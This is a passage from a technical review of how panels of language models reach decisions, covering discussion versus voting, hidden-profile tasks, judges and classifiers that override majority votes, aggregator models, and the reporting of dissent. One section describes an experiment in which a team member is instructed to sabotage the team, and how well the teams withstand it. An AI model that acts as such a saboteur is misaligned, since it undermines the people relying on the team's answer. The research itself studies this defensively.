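| SimpleQA | 52.0% | 44% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| HLE (text only) | 29.0% | 14% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 61% | 63% | 75% | 79.0% |

The paper's headline result is that teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below at-least-one-correct accuracy, not their best member's accuracy. These percentages are relative. On HLE, for example, the gap is (47.5 − 28) / 47.5, or 41.1%. The paper's conclusion describes these as losses "even when told who the expert is", but the figures in its table are for teams that were not told. For teams that were told, the same calculation gives 3.7% to 24.2%.

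Teams that knew the expert also beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, by between 1.5 and 8 points. A working system could not easily reproduce this, because the researchers used the answer key to name whichever model did best on each question as its expert. The optimised prompt for SimpleQA also stated that the expert's first answer was known to be correct. These results show that teams used the hint, but they fell short of the ceiling they would have reached by always copying the named expert, so they sometimes abandoned the expert's answer during discussion.

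Without the hint, discussion still did better than a plain vote on all five benchmarks. Some of the differences are only two or three questions, but on HLE discussion scored 28% against 14% for the vote, almost matching GPT-5 alone. When one member is much stronger than the rest, the weaker members can outvote it, whereas discussion can move some of them towards its answer. Discussion therefore did hold the experts back, as the title claims, but less than voting did.

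Pappu and colleagues contrast their teams with human teams, which earlier studies found could match an expert once the members knew who the expert was. Without that knowledge, human groups do not generally match their best member. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026) compared groups of language models with 500 human group chats about a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over. The human groups' average score rose after discussion in 63.8% of chats, but it exceeded the best member's first score in only 18.4% and fell below it in 47.8%.

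Groups of models showed the same pattern. When exactly one of three models started with the right answer, the group's average score ended below that model's in 46% to 51% of cases. The range for human groups was 53% to 79%, though it came from only 96 chats. Tak and colleagues found a larger difference between models and people in their conversations. Models followed majorities more often and brought up fewer of the choices that only one member had made.

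### Resistance to a saboteur

Compromise may help when one team member is dishonest. Pappu and colleagues gave one member the worst possible ranking in the two survival tasks and told it to make the team perform badly. The teams' rankings were only slightly worse than without the saboteur. The researchers suggest that teams dilute bad advice in the same way they dilute an expert's advice.

The test had only three runs per condition and did not include a team that had learned to defer to experts, so it does not show that deference would have made the teams more vulnerable. The final majority vote could also have blocked a lone saboteur without any compromise. The suggested trade-off is still plausible, because a team told to copy whichever member the system names as the expert has little protection if the system names the wrong one.

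### Voting compared with required agreement

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker et al., 2025) compared consensus requirements with voting in teams of three copies of a Llama 3 model, each given a different specialist role. Under the consensus rules, the copies took turns improving the current answer and stating whether they agreed with it, until more than half, more than two-thirds or all of them agreed, depending on the rule. Under the voting rules, they normally discussed the question for three rounds and then voted on their final answers.

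The table gives averages over the three consensus rules and three of the four voting rules. It omits the fourth, approval voting, because that rule often failed to produce a decision. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and gives partial credit. StrategyQA requires several steps of reasoning, and MuSR consists of long murder mysteries.

| Benchmark | Voting, 8B model | Consensus, 8B model | Single answer with reasoning, 70B model | Voting, 70B model | Consensus, 70B model |
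|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.7 | 54.0 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.1 | 36.0 | 60.8 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA | 29.7 | 31.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 56.7 | 43.6 | 68.0 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA | 58.6 | 58.4 | 78.2 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR | 54.8 | 28.4 | 66.8 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

With the smaller model, consensus beat voting by an average of 2.8 points on the first three benchmarks, which mainly test knowledge. Voting did better by an average of 13.2 points on the other three, which test reasoning. Kaesberg and colleagues recommend choosing the rule by the type of task, but the results for the larger model weaken that advice. Voting's 26-point advantage on MuSR disappeared, because it had arisen largely from the smaller model failing to follow the prompt under the consensus rules. Only the advantage on SQuAD remained large, and a single copy that reasoned step by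 step beat both kinds of team on four of the six benchmarks.

On SQuAD, with the smaller model, voting did better on questions that the passage answered, and consensus did better on questions that it did not, especially when all members had to agree. This may be because "unknown" is an easy answer to agree on, much like the vague sentence about the amendment. Agreeing on it would help when the passage has no answer but hurt when one member has found one. Kaesberg and colleagues instead attribute the benefit of consensus to repeated checking, and their experiment does not distinguish the two explanations.

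Even when all three members had to agree, 59.5% of the MMLU discussions ended in the first round, usually because the others accepted or slightly improved the first member's draft. Consensus took 1.4 rounds on average and voting took 3.4, so the comparison between them also reflects different amounts of discussion. Approval voting, in which members can support as many answers as they like, failed to produce a decision in 59% of MMLU discussions because members tended to approve every answer.

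On StrategyQA, having every member write its own answer before the discussion raised accuracy by 3.3 points on average. A stricter version, in which members shared only their latest answers with one another, raised accuracy under the voting rules by 7.4 points. More rounds of discussion before a vote tended to lower accuracy slightly.

### When the deciding facts are scattered

In the examples so far, every member could have found the right answer alone, but sometimes no member can because each has only part of the evidence. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus described this problem, now called a *hidden profile*. The facts every member has point to a wrong option, while the facts that reveal the right one are divided among the members.

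Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four members must choose where to evacuate people. All four know that West City has hotels ready and lies across a bridge, that East Town has shelter and volunteers and lies beyond a tunnel, and that North Hill has only a school without privacy and a mudslide on its walking trails. Each member also knows one more fact:

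- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel, so the right choice is North Hill, which also has a driveway. No single fact shows this. If the members vote on their first opinions, North Hill is unlikely to get any votes. At-least-one-correct accuracy is then close to zero, and weighting or ranking the answers won't help unless the members exchange evidence first.

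Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks. They took or adapted some from earlier research and had GPT-4.1 write most of the rest, keeping only those that it usually solved with all the facts and rarely solved with only one member's share. Across 15 models, members were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single model with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. The best team, made up of copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%. People have the same difficulty. On three of the tasks, discussion raised human accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, while people who had all the facts reached 60.4%. Discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 0.8% to 23.3%, while it reached 73.3% when given all the facts.

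To find out where the discussions failed, Li and colleagues made every member disclose all its facts in the first round. On 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models could combine the facts once they had them, but in the original discussions they had often agreed on an option before anyone mentioned the deciding facts. In a separate test on three tasks, asking GPT-4.1 to share everything raised accuracy only to 46.7%.

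Combining the facts is harder in other tasks. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), which studied pairs of models given different parts of the information, found that how well a pair integrated its facts was the strongest single predictor of its losses. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) attributes failures to both insufficient exchange and weak reasoning and mathematics. Sharing the facts solves the problem only if a model could answer the question when given all of them, and HiddenBench included only tasks that met this condition.

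### Discussions that bring out the facts

The simplest remedy is to show every member all the evidence, but this may be impossible if the documents are too long or confidential. Li and colleagues tested a short procedure for such cases. In each of two rounds, every member shares one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes. Accuracy on the 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 80.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the evacuation task, each member has only eight facts, so a few short messages can convey most of the important ones, but a member with hundreds of pages would have to recognise which facts the others lack.

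Telling members to disagree is less reliable. One adversarial member in a team of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% on three tasks, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. An instruction to dissent adds no evidence, and it can disrupt a team that was already sharing its facts.

*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a controller that steers the discussion without answering the question. After each message, the controller estimates how uncertain the members are, how much they disagree and whether the message contained anything new. It then prompts a member to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or supply a new fact. It directs requests for evidence to the member that has spoken least. Across 12 models, the best version averaged 83% on HiddenBench, compared with 26% for discussion in a fixed order and about 70% for single models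 with all the facts. The controller's scores are all multiples of 1/45, which suggests that they cover fewer tasks than the other two figures, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Removing the controller's ability to call on quiet members reduced performance the most.

Similar prompting can help people. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three people tried to choose the best of three job candidates from scattered information. In some groups, a language model that did not know the candidates' ratings summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and argued against early agreement. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of these groups, compared with 32.6% of groups without the model.

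Better sharing of facts may explain only part of that gain. Groups without the model mentioned an average of 1.7 privately held facts about the right candidate. The average was 2.3 when the model addressed the whole group. When it messaged members privately, the average was 1.9, which was not a significant increase, yet both versions produced the same accuracy. Groups with the model were also much more likely to vote unanimously, and the researchers counted a decision as correct only if it was unanimous. Some groups without the model may have had a majority for the right candidate but failed to persuade the last member.

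## Deciding when to overturn the majority

Overriding a vote can recover a correct answer that lost. But the majority is right in most split votes, so a method that overrides votes has more chances to discard a correct answer than to recover one.

### Counting rescues and regressions

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, set out the arithmetic. If a method makes R rescues and D regressions on N questions, accuracy changes by

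ΔA = (R − D) / N.

Overrides that replace one wrong answer with another have no effect. If O is the total number of overrides, the same change is

ΔA = (O/N) · (R/O − D/O),

which separates how often the method overrides the vote from how often those overrides help or harm.

Suppose a panel splits on 1,000 questions, with the majority right on 750 and the minority right on 250. A judge model overturns 60% of the wrong majorities and 24% of the right ones. It corrects 150 answers but makes 180 others wrong, so accuracy on these questions falls by three points even though the judge found most of the correct minorities. Right majorities are three times as common as wrong ones here, so to improve accuracy the judge has to be more than three times as likely to overturn a wrong majority as a right one, and it is only 2.5 times as likely.

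A verifier's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its value, because its vote matters only on close questions. Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, had one model answer each mathematics problem seven times, scored each answer as a right or wrong vote, and replaced one of those votes with that of a second model, the verifier. This can change the majority only if the original vote was four to three. When GPT-4o-mini verified a panel of DeepSeek-V4-Flash answers, it was right on 54.9% of these close questions. The panel's majority was already right on 74.5% of them, so adding the verifier lowered accuracy on them by 11.2 points. When the models swapped roles, accuracy on the close questions rose by 24.2 points. In a small programming test, another verifier was right 87% of the time overall but only 36% of the time on the 14 close cases.

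Scoring votes only as right or wrong exaggerates the harm because it counts different wrong answers as votes for the same answer. When Shu counted the votes for each distinct answer, the 11.2-point loss shrank to 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. The strong verifier still gained 15.0 points on the questions where one vote could change the outcome.

### A judge that reads the answers

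The most obvious judge is another language model. He et al. gave GPT-4o the full record of each debate that ended in a two-to-one split and let it choose the winner. It picked the minority in 70 of the 175 splits where the minority was right (40.0%) and in 94 of the 511 where it was wrong (18.4%). It was 2.2 times as likely to override the majority when the minority was right, but it needed a ratio of 2.9 to break even because the minority was wrong 2.9 times as often as it was right. He et al. estimated that this lowered accuracy by 1.37 percentage points across all questions. The true loss may be smaller, because they counted every switch to a wrong answer as a regression, even if the majority was also wrong. If that was true of 24 of the 94 switches, the judge did no net harm.

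*ARBITER* (Cai, Kulik and Choudhury, 2026) reports worse results when a small model judges its own answers. In one test on arithmetic word problems, the model compared summaries of the competing answers and overrode the majority 42 times. It corrected a wrong answer in 7 of those cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 29. On 242 questions where its samples disagreed, the model chose the right answer from the full solutions between 43.0% and 61.6% of the time, depending on the version of the test, while the plain vote was right 78.1% of the time. When a model judges its own solutions, it may well miss the same mistakes it made in writing them.

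Judges are most useful when the right answer is rare among the candidates. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), a model read four partial solutions and wrote its own answer. When exactly one of the four was right, the model scored 67.2% and a vote scored 15.6%. When two or more were right, the model scored 88.7% and the vote scored 96.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. When none was right, the model scored 15.5%, compared with 27.7% when it attempted the problem without seeing any candidates. Reading only wrong solutions apparently made it less likely to find the right answer.

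A trained verifier in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) had a similar weakness. On GSM8K questions where most samples were right, it chose a right answer 92.7% of the time, compared with 99.7% for the majority vote. This loss offset most of its gains on other questions, leaving it about one point ahead overall. On Countdown, a set of number puzzles, it was nearly perfect where the majority was right, and it reduced the overall error rate from the vote's 24.7% to 3.1%.

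A judge may also beat the vote by solving the question itself, even if it is bad at choosing between answers. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separated the two abilities using questions about videos. Among five judges, the weakest gained the most from seeing the candidate answers. But weak judges also tended to choose an answer by its position in the list instead of by the video. Some real skill at selection remained after these checks. On one benchmark, a judge from a different model beat the vote by 7.94 points.

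### A classifier that reads the course of the debate

He and colleagues argue that a judge model shares too many blind spots with the debaters, so they instead trained a LightGBM model, which combines many small decision trees, to decide when to override the majority. It uses 22 features of the debate to estimate the probability that the minority is right. Ten describe how the members argued, such as whether the minority held its position throughout and how often members endorsed each side's reasoning. Four describe the votes, such as how many different answers the members started with.

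The other eight features come from GPT-4o, which scored each side's reasoning from 1 to 5 and noted, for example, whether the minority had found an error in the majority's argument. The classifier therefore still relies on language models, but less than a judge does. Without these eight features, it made 32 rescues and 7 regressions, and still gained 1.43 points.

With all 22 features, the classifier made 39 rescues and 9 regressions, so 81.2% of its overrides were right. It recovered only 22.3% of the correct minorities, but still raised accuracy by 1.71 points. The judge found almost twice as many correct minorities but lowered accuracy.

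These figures are probably too favourable because of how the researchers set the thresholds. They soundly divided the splits into five parts and predicted each part with a classifier trained on the other four. But they then tried 91 probability thresholds for each benchmark, kept the one that gave the largest gain without overturning more than 5% of correct majorities, and reported the gain on the same predictions. On ARC-Challenge, they had only 33 splits from which to choose the threshold. He and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overfitting, where a threshold may suit these questions by luck. They found a gain each time they repeated the whole procedure with 20 random seeds, but they chose the thresholds in the same way each time.

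A single threshold for all six benchmarks gave a gain of 1.08 points. The researchers also chose this threshold using the predictions they tested it on, but choosing one threshold leaves much less room for luck than choosing six. Any common threshold from 0.61 to 0.95 gave some gain, so the classifier probably helps on questions like these, though by how much is uncertain. A company would need its own labelled disagreements to set a threshold for a new kind of question.

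### Comparing solutions where they part

Long solutions often share most of their steps, and a judge that reads them whole can miss the step that matters. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentAuditor, a system that compares solutions where they diverge. It cuts each solution into steps and merges steps with similar meanings, so that the solutions form a tree. At each fork, an auditor model sees the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch, then picks the branch with better support. In a problem about pizzas, for example, one wrong solution added slices of two different sizes together, and another counted a guest that the problem did not mention. Each mistake was easier to see beside the corresponding step in a correct solution.

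The researchers also trained the auditor on pairs of branches, one leading to a right answer and the other to a wrong one. They included cases with different numbers of supporters on each side, so the auditor could not simply learn to follow the larger group. The table gives accuracy separately for questions where the majority was right and questions where only a minority was. AMC is a mathematics competition, and the "solver" is a model that works out the problem again.

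| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Judge model | 89.6% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| Solver | 76.9% | 34.7% | 75.0% | 3.6% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% |

On GSM8K, AgentAuditor recovered almost two-thirds of the correct minorities and lost 2.7% of the right majorities, so it would raise accuracy even if right majorities were 20 times as common as correct minorities. The judge recovered only 6.7% of the correct minorities and lost 10.4% of the right majorities, so it would lower accuracy on any ordinary mix of questions. The AMC figures are less reliable. Nearly all are multiples of one-twelfth or one-eleventh, which suggests each column may cover only about a dozen questions.

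Yang and colleagues also tested the system on two sets of factual questions, about 2,400 from MuSiQue and 3,000 from TriviaQA, with three answers to each question. Their published rates imply roughly the following counts.

| Method | MuSiQue rescues | MuSiQue regressions | TriviaQA rescues | TriviaQA regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | 147 | 131 | 152 | 192 |
| AgentAuditor, untrained | 124 | 63 | 105 | 73 |
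| AgentAuditor, trained | 186 | 80 | 137 | 32 |

On TriviaQA, the judge recovered more correct answers than the trained auditor but introduced six times as many errors, so it lowered accuracy by 1.3 points while the auditor raised it by 3.5. The untrained auditor also beat the majority vote on both datasets, which suggests that comparing the forks is useful in itself. It is unclear how much of the remaining improvement depends on the tree, because the ordinary judge did not receive the same training.

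Changing only the order of the branches also changed 11.9% of the auditor's decisions on MuSiQue and 6.1% on TriviaQA, although accuracy hardly moved. The gains were smaller with better panels. On GSM8K, AgentAuditor added 3.3 to 4.1 points to the accuracy of the vote with a small Llama model, and 0.4 to 0.7 points with a stronger Qwen model. It could not fix most of the vote's errors, because none of the three answers was right in 83% of them on MuSiQue and 76% on TriviaQA.

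### A model trained to combine solutions

An arbiter that can write a new answer avoids this limit. Zhao and colleagues, whose voting results on four mathematics contests appear earlier, trained a small model called AggLM to read eight solutions and produce a final one, correcting and combining them where necessary. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many responses and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. The reward was 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

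The table shows results with solutions from Qwen3-8B, a stronger model than the one that generated AggLM's training solutions. The untrained aggregator is the same small model with the same instructions.

| Contest | Vote of eight | Untrained aggregator | AggLM | At least one of eight right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% | 85.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 78.7% | 76.7% | 79.7% | 83.5% |
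| HMMT 2024 | 44.6% | 48.6% | 53.0% | 61.7% |
| HMMT 2025 | 56.4% | 57.6% | 60.7% | 65.5% |

AggLM helped most on HMMT 2024, where the majority vote had lost the most correct answers, though its gain of 8.4 points there amounts to only two or three problems. It improved on the vote most when the leading answer had few votes and roughly matched the vote when the leading answer had many. Reward models, which score each solution, usually did worse than the vote in this comparison, even though some were about 40 times the size of AggLM.

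AggLM's accuracy depended on the mix of training examples. Zhao and colleagues called an example hard if the majority of its eight solutions was wrong, and easy otherwise. With solutions from a smaller Qwen model on AIME 2024, AggLM scored 64.2% after training only on hard examples, below the 67.9% from a plain majority vote. It scored 70.7% when they added half as many easy examples as hard ones, and 66.2% when they kept all the easy examples. Training only on wrong majorities does little to teach a model when to trust the majority, while a model trained mostly on right majorities can do well by following them.

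Some of AggLM's success comes from solving problems itself rather than choosing among answers. In one published example, all eight candidate solutions were wrong. AggLM reworked the geometry, reached the correct answer of 510, and kept that answer even though one candidate had given 508. AggLM can therefore score higher than the at-least-one-correct column, though the column is still a useful comparison. Training the solution-writing model further on the same problems gave much smaller gains, so practice at mathematics doesn't explain all of AggLM's improvement.

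### Gathering new evidence after the vote

A system can also keep the vote as its default and gather more evidence on disputed questions. Cai and colleagues adopted this approach after their attempts at judging failed. Their method takes 24 samples and compares only the two leading answers. It then collects two kinds of new solutions from the same model. In "framed" solutions, the model states what the problem is asking before solving it. In "guided" solutions, it starts from one of the competing readings of the problem. The method overrides the vote if

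ln((b₂ + 1)/(b₁ + 1)) + r_f · ln((f₂ + 1)/(f₁ + 1)) + r_g · ln((g₂ + 1)/(g₁ + 1)) > 0.

Here b, f and g count the original, framed and guided solutions, and the subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the leading answer and the runner-up. r_f and r_g are the shares of framed and guided solutions that ended on either of those two answers, so a source that produces mostly other answers gets less weight.

In one case, the original vote was 18 to 4 for a wrong answer. The 24 framed attempts favoured the right answer by 13 to 8, and the four guided attempts favoured it by 4 to 0. These counts give terms of −1.34, 0.39 and 1.61, which add up to 0.66, so the right answer wins. Four guided solutions can outweigh a 14-vote lead because the formula treats each kind of evidence as a single opinion, however many samples it includes.

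Across three models and three mathematics benchmarks, the method overrode the majority 168 times, correcting a wrong answer in 78 cases and replacing a correct answer with a wrong one in 35. The net gain of 43 correct answers over 6,267 cases is about 0.7 percentage points. Accuracy rose in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark and stayed the same in the other. Taking 56 samples instead of 24 did not help on GSM8K, so more computation alone does not explain the gain there. The gain is still small, perhaps because all the evidence comes from the model that made the original mistake.

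Ma and Zhang compared this kind of evidence with two others. They used 150 problems from five recent mathematics contests and three open reasoning models: an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 (R1-8B), OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. For each problem, they took a majority vote over 16 solutions from one model. They then collected eight more answers and overrode the vote only if at least k of the eight agreed on a different answer, where k was 5, 6, 7 or 8.

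The original votes were right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 solutions was right 87.7% of the time. So when the vote was wrong, at least one solution was right only 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%).

The eight further answers came from one of three sources:

- **More reasoning by the same model** almost never changed the vote. It raised accuracy by 0.74 points at k = 5 and 0.15 at k = 6, and made no overrides at stricter settings. At k = 5, when the original vote was wrong, the new answers failed to agree sufficiently 60% of the time and confirmed the wrong answer 31% of the time.
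- **Programs** did better. The model wrote Python code to compute the answer, and the researchers ran it. At k = 5, programs made 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 cases. At k = 6, they made 2.59 rescues and no regressions. Stricter settings also produced no regressions but fewer rescues.
- **Reasoning by another model** depended on which model was better. At k = 5, more accurate helpers made 9.04 rescues per 100 cases and raised accuracy by about 8.6 points. Less accurate helpers lowered it by 1.19 points at k = 5 and raised it by at most 0.52 at stricter settings, and none of these changes was clearly different from zero.

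Programs may help because a computer calculates exactly, whereas a model can repeat an arithmetic slip or overlook a case. In a separate test, Ma and Zhang took programs written by gpt-oss-20b and either ran them or asked the model to predict their output. Running them raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while the predictions never overturned the majority. This supports the explanation, but the majority was overturned on only five distinct questions. A program based on a misread problem can also run correctly and still give the wrong answer, and many programs produced no usable answer.

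Requiring more agreement reduced regressions mainly by reducing overrides. With more accurate helpers, 84% of overrides were rescues at k = 7, compared with 54% at k = 8. The k = 8 figure covers only five distinct questions, too few to show that unanimous helpers are less reliable, but it doesn't support the assumption that they are more reliable. Programs unanimously overrode the vote on only eight questions.

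### Using the stronger model alone

Even if an override improves a weak model's vote, it may be a poor use of a strong model. Ma and Zhang therefore compared each pair of models with its stronger member alone. The table shows the three pairs in which the helper was the more accurate model, at k = 5, where such helpers gained most.

| Original vote | Helper | Original vote alone | With overrides | Helper alone, 16 solutions | Helper alone, 8 solutions |
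|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | gpt-oss-20b | 69.6% | 76.7% | 81.3% | 78.0% |
| R1-8B | Qwen3-30B | 69.6% | 83.6% | 84.2% | 84.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B | 81.3% | 86.0% | 84.2% | 84.0% |

Combining R1-8B with Qwen3-30B raised R1-8B's accuracy by 14 points, but a vote over the same eight Qwen solutions alone scored slightly higher. R1-8B's 16 solutions required extra computation without improving accuracy. Only the last pair scored higher than its stronger model. The gain was 1.8 points, with a confidence interval from -0.7 to 4.4. The experiment therefore does not show that combining models is better than using the stronger one alone, though it is too small to rule out a modest advantage for models of similar ability.

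Some of the more favourable results lack the same comparison. He and colleagues' classifier uses GPT-4o to assess debates among cheaper models, but their baselines do not include GPT-4o's own answers. The comparison also assumes that a company knows which model is stronger on its kind of question. Ma and Zhang caution that their results cover only competition mathematics and three open models, and that they chose the set of 150 problems after seeing the results, though the full set of 183 eligible problems gave similar gains.

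### When the evidence is strong enough

Evidence justifies overriding the majority only if it is much more likely to appear when the minority is right than when the majority is right. If the majority is right three times as often as the minority, the evidence must be more than three times as likely to appear when the minority is right. A persuasive argument often fails this test, because models also write persuasive arguments for wrong answers. More solutions from the same model are also weak evidence, because they tend to repeat its mistakes.

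Checks that do not depend on a model's opinion are more promising. In the contract example, a judge's preference for the two dissenters' explanation adds little. But if a program retrieves the amendment they cited and the text does set a 60-day notice period for this kind of termination, that is strong evidence for their answer, because such a clause would rarely be there if the right answer were 30 days. In mathematics, running code or comparing two solutions at the exact step where they disagree can serve a similar purpose. Without such a check, following the vote is the safer default until the company has measured rescues and regressions on past disagreements, using different cases to set the threshold and to test it.

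Errors also often differ in cost, which the accounting does not reflect. Giving notice a month too early may cost the company little, while giving it too late could bind the company to another year of the contract. If late notice would cost ten times as much, the company should act on the 60-day answer whenever its probability exceeds one in eleven, even if 30 days is more likely.

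## Reporting the disagreement instead of settling it

When the evidence is too weak to justify overriding the majority, a system can show how the answers split, decline to answer or pass the case to a person instead of presenting the majority answer as settled. The table applies these options to the contract example.

| Form | What the company receives | What it may not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Vote count | 30 days, from three of five models | What the other two answered, and why |
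| Minority answer with reasons | 30 days, with a note that two models answered 60 and cited an amendment | Whether the amendment applies |
| Abstention | No answer, because the panel split | Both answers and the reasons for them |
| Escalation | An answer from a lawyer who has reviewed the case | That the models disagreed, unless the lawyer mentions it |

The note about the amendment is the most useful of these to a company without a lawyer at hand, because it identifies something to check. With only a count, the company would know to be cautious but not what to check.

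If the members discuss the question before voting, the final vote will not show any dissent they abandoned. The system therefore has to keep each member's first answer and reasons, and show whose answer changed.

### What a summary can leave out

Five long replies are tedious to read, so a system will often have another model summarise them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested whether summaries of public opinion, rather than of factual answers, keep minority views. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. Participants also said whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. Eighteen models summarised the opinions, and a smaller model trained on human ratings scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion.

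Every model's summaries represented self-described minorities less well than everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. When the researchers instead used a program to pick out unusual opinions, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size alone does not explain these gaps.

These gaps are small, and the scoring model's ratings correlated with human ratings at only about 0.48. Some self-described minority opinions were also vague, such as a participant's remark that more data was needed, and a good summary might give them little space.

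Summaries can also give minority views too much weight. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements a group of people might all endorse. Its first drafts weighted majority and minority views in proportion to the number of people who held them. After participants critiqued these drafts, the revised versions gave minorities more than their proportional weight.

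It makes sense to weight views by how many hold them when summarizing opinions, but not when a panel is looking for a correct answer. If one model in five has found the amendment, it deserves far more than a fifth of the summary. A safer design has a program copy each minority answer and its supporting quotation word for word, and keeps the full replies available, as Microsoft's Model Council does. The Habermas Machine's results suggest also letting the dissenting model object to the draft before the user sees it.

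### How much a reviewer would have to read

Passing every disagreement to a person can take a lot of that person's time. In the experiment by He and colleagues, a reviewer would have had to read 686 of the 1,754 questions to find the 175 on which the majority was wrong and the lone dissenter was right. That is about four questions read for each correct dissenter, ranging from two on CommonsenseQA to seven on WinoGrande.

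A reviewer who always recognised the right answer would raise accuracy from 74.3% to at least 84.3%. A reviewer who makes mistakes could gain much less. If the majority was right in all of the other 511 splits, the vote was right in 74.5% of splits, and a reviewer would have to pick the right side more often than that to improve accuracy. One who picked it 90% of the time would correct about 158 wrong answers and overturn about 51 right ones, for a gain of 6.1 percentage points.

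Reading the most suspicious splits first would help on some kinds of question. The classifier that He and colleagues built to override votes automatically could instead rank the splits for a reviewer. Given one split with a correct minority and one without, it ranked the one with the correct minority higher 95.7% of the time on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K but only 58.1% of the time on WinoGrande, compared with 50% for guessing.

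About 276 other wrong answers had no correct dissenter to report. A careful reviewer might still catch some of these in splits where both sides were wrong. The rest are among the 1,068 questions that did not split two to one, where up to 26% of the panel's answers could be wrong. A company that reviews only splits would miss these errors, so it should also check a random sample of the remaining answers.

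### Answering only when confident

A system can also answer the easier cases itself and measure how often it is right on those. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a method for judge models that choose the better of two texts. A cheap model judges first. If its confidence is below a threshold, a stronger model takes over. If the strongest model is also unsure, the system abstains.

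To produce the confidence score, the same model judges each pair several times, usually five, after reading a different set of example preferences each time, and the system averages the resulting probabilities. In one test, this cut GPT-4's average calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095. Most of the benefit apparently came from varying the prompt rather than from simulating different people's tastes, because examples with random labels still cut the error to 0.113.

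The user chooses a tolerable rate of disagreement with people, α, and the method sets the thresholds so that

P(verdict matches the human majority | the system gives a verdict) ≥ 1 − α.

The method needs a few hundred comparisons that people have already judged. For each threshold, it counts how often the model disagrees with people on the comparisons the model would answer, then calculates an upper confidence limit for the true disagreement rate. It starts with the strictest threshold and loosens it as long as the limit stays within α.

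Suppose α is 10% and a threshold lets the model answer 200 of the labelled comparisons. If the model disagrees with people on 12, the upper limit on the disagreement rate at 90% confidence is about 8.8%, so the threshold is acceptable. If it disagrees on 15, the observed rate is only 7.5%, but the upper limit is about 10.5%, so the threshold fails.

With a target of 90% agreement with people on pairs of summaries, the system gave a verdict on 55.7% of cases. It met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random divisions of the data, in line with the 90% confidence level Jung and colleagues had set. Accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever its confidence was at least 90% met the target in only 42.0% of the divisions. On chatbot replies, the system met a target of 85% agreement while judging 63.2% of cases. GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it had to judge every case.

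The guarantee is about agreement with human judgments, and where several people judged the same pair, the majority's choice counts as correct. A judge model that shares a common human misconception is therefore scored as correct. The guarantee also applies only on average across the cases the system answers, so it limits how often confident errors occur but doesn't show which answers are wrong. It assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones.

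The system tended to abstain on disputed cases. On average, 81.5% of human raters chose the more popular option when it abstained, compared with 90.2% when it answered. But even on the cases it answered, about one rater in ten disagreed with the majority, and a verdict alone doesn't show that disagreement.

### How dissent affects human groups

A dissent report is useful only if its readers make better decisions with it. Experiments on human groups offer indirect evidence on whether they do. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose the best of four candidates for a pilot's job. In most groups, the facts each member started with tended to favour the wrong candidates, a setup called a hidden profile. The researchers formed the groups according to which candidate each member initially preferred.

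| Initial preferences | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All prefer the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagree, and all are wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagree, and one is right | 42 | 62% |

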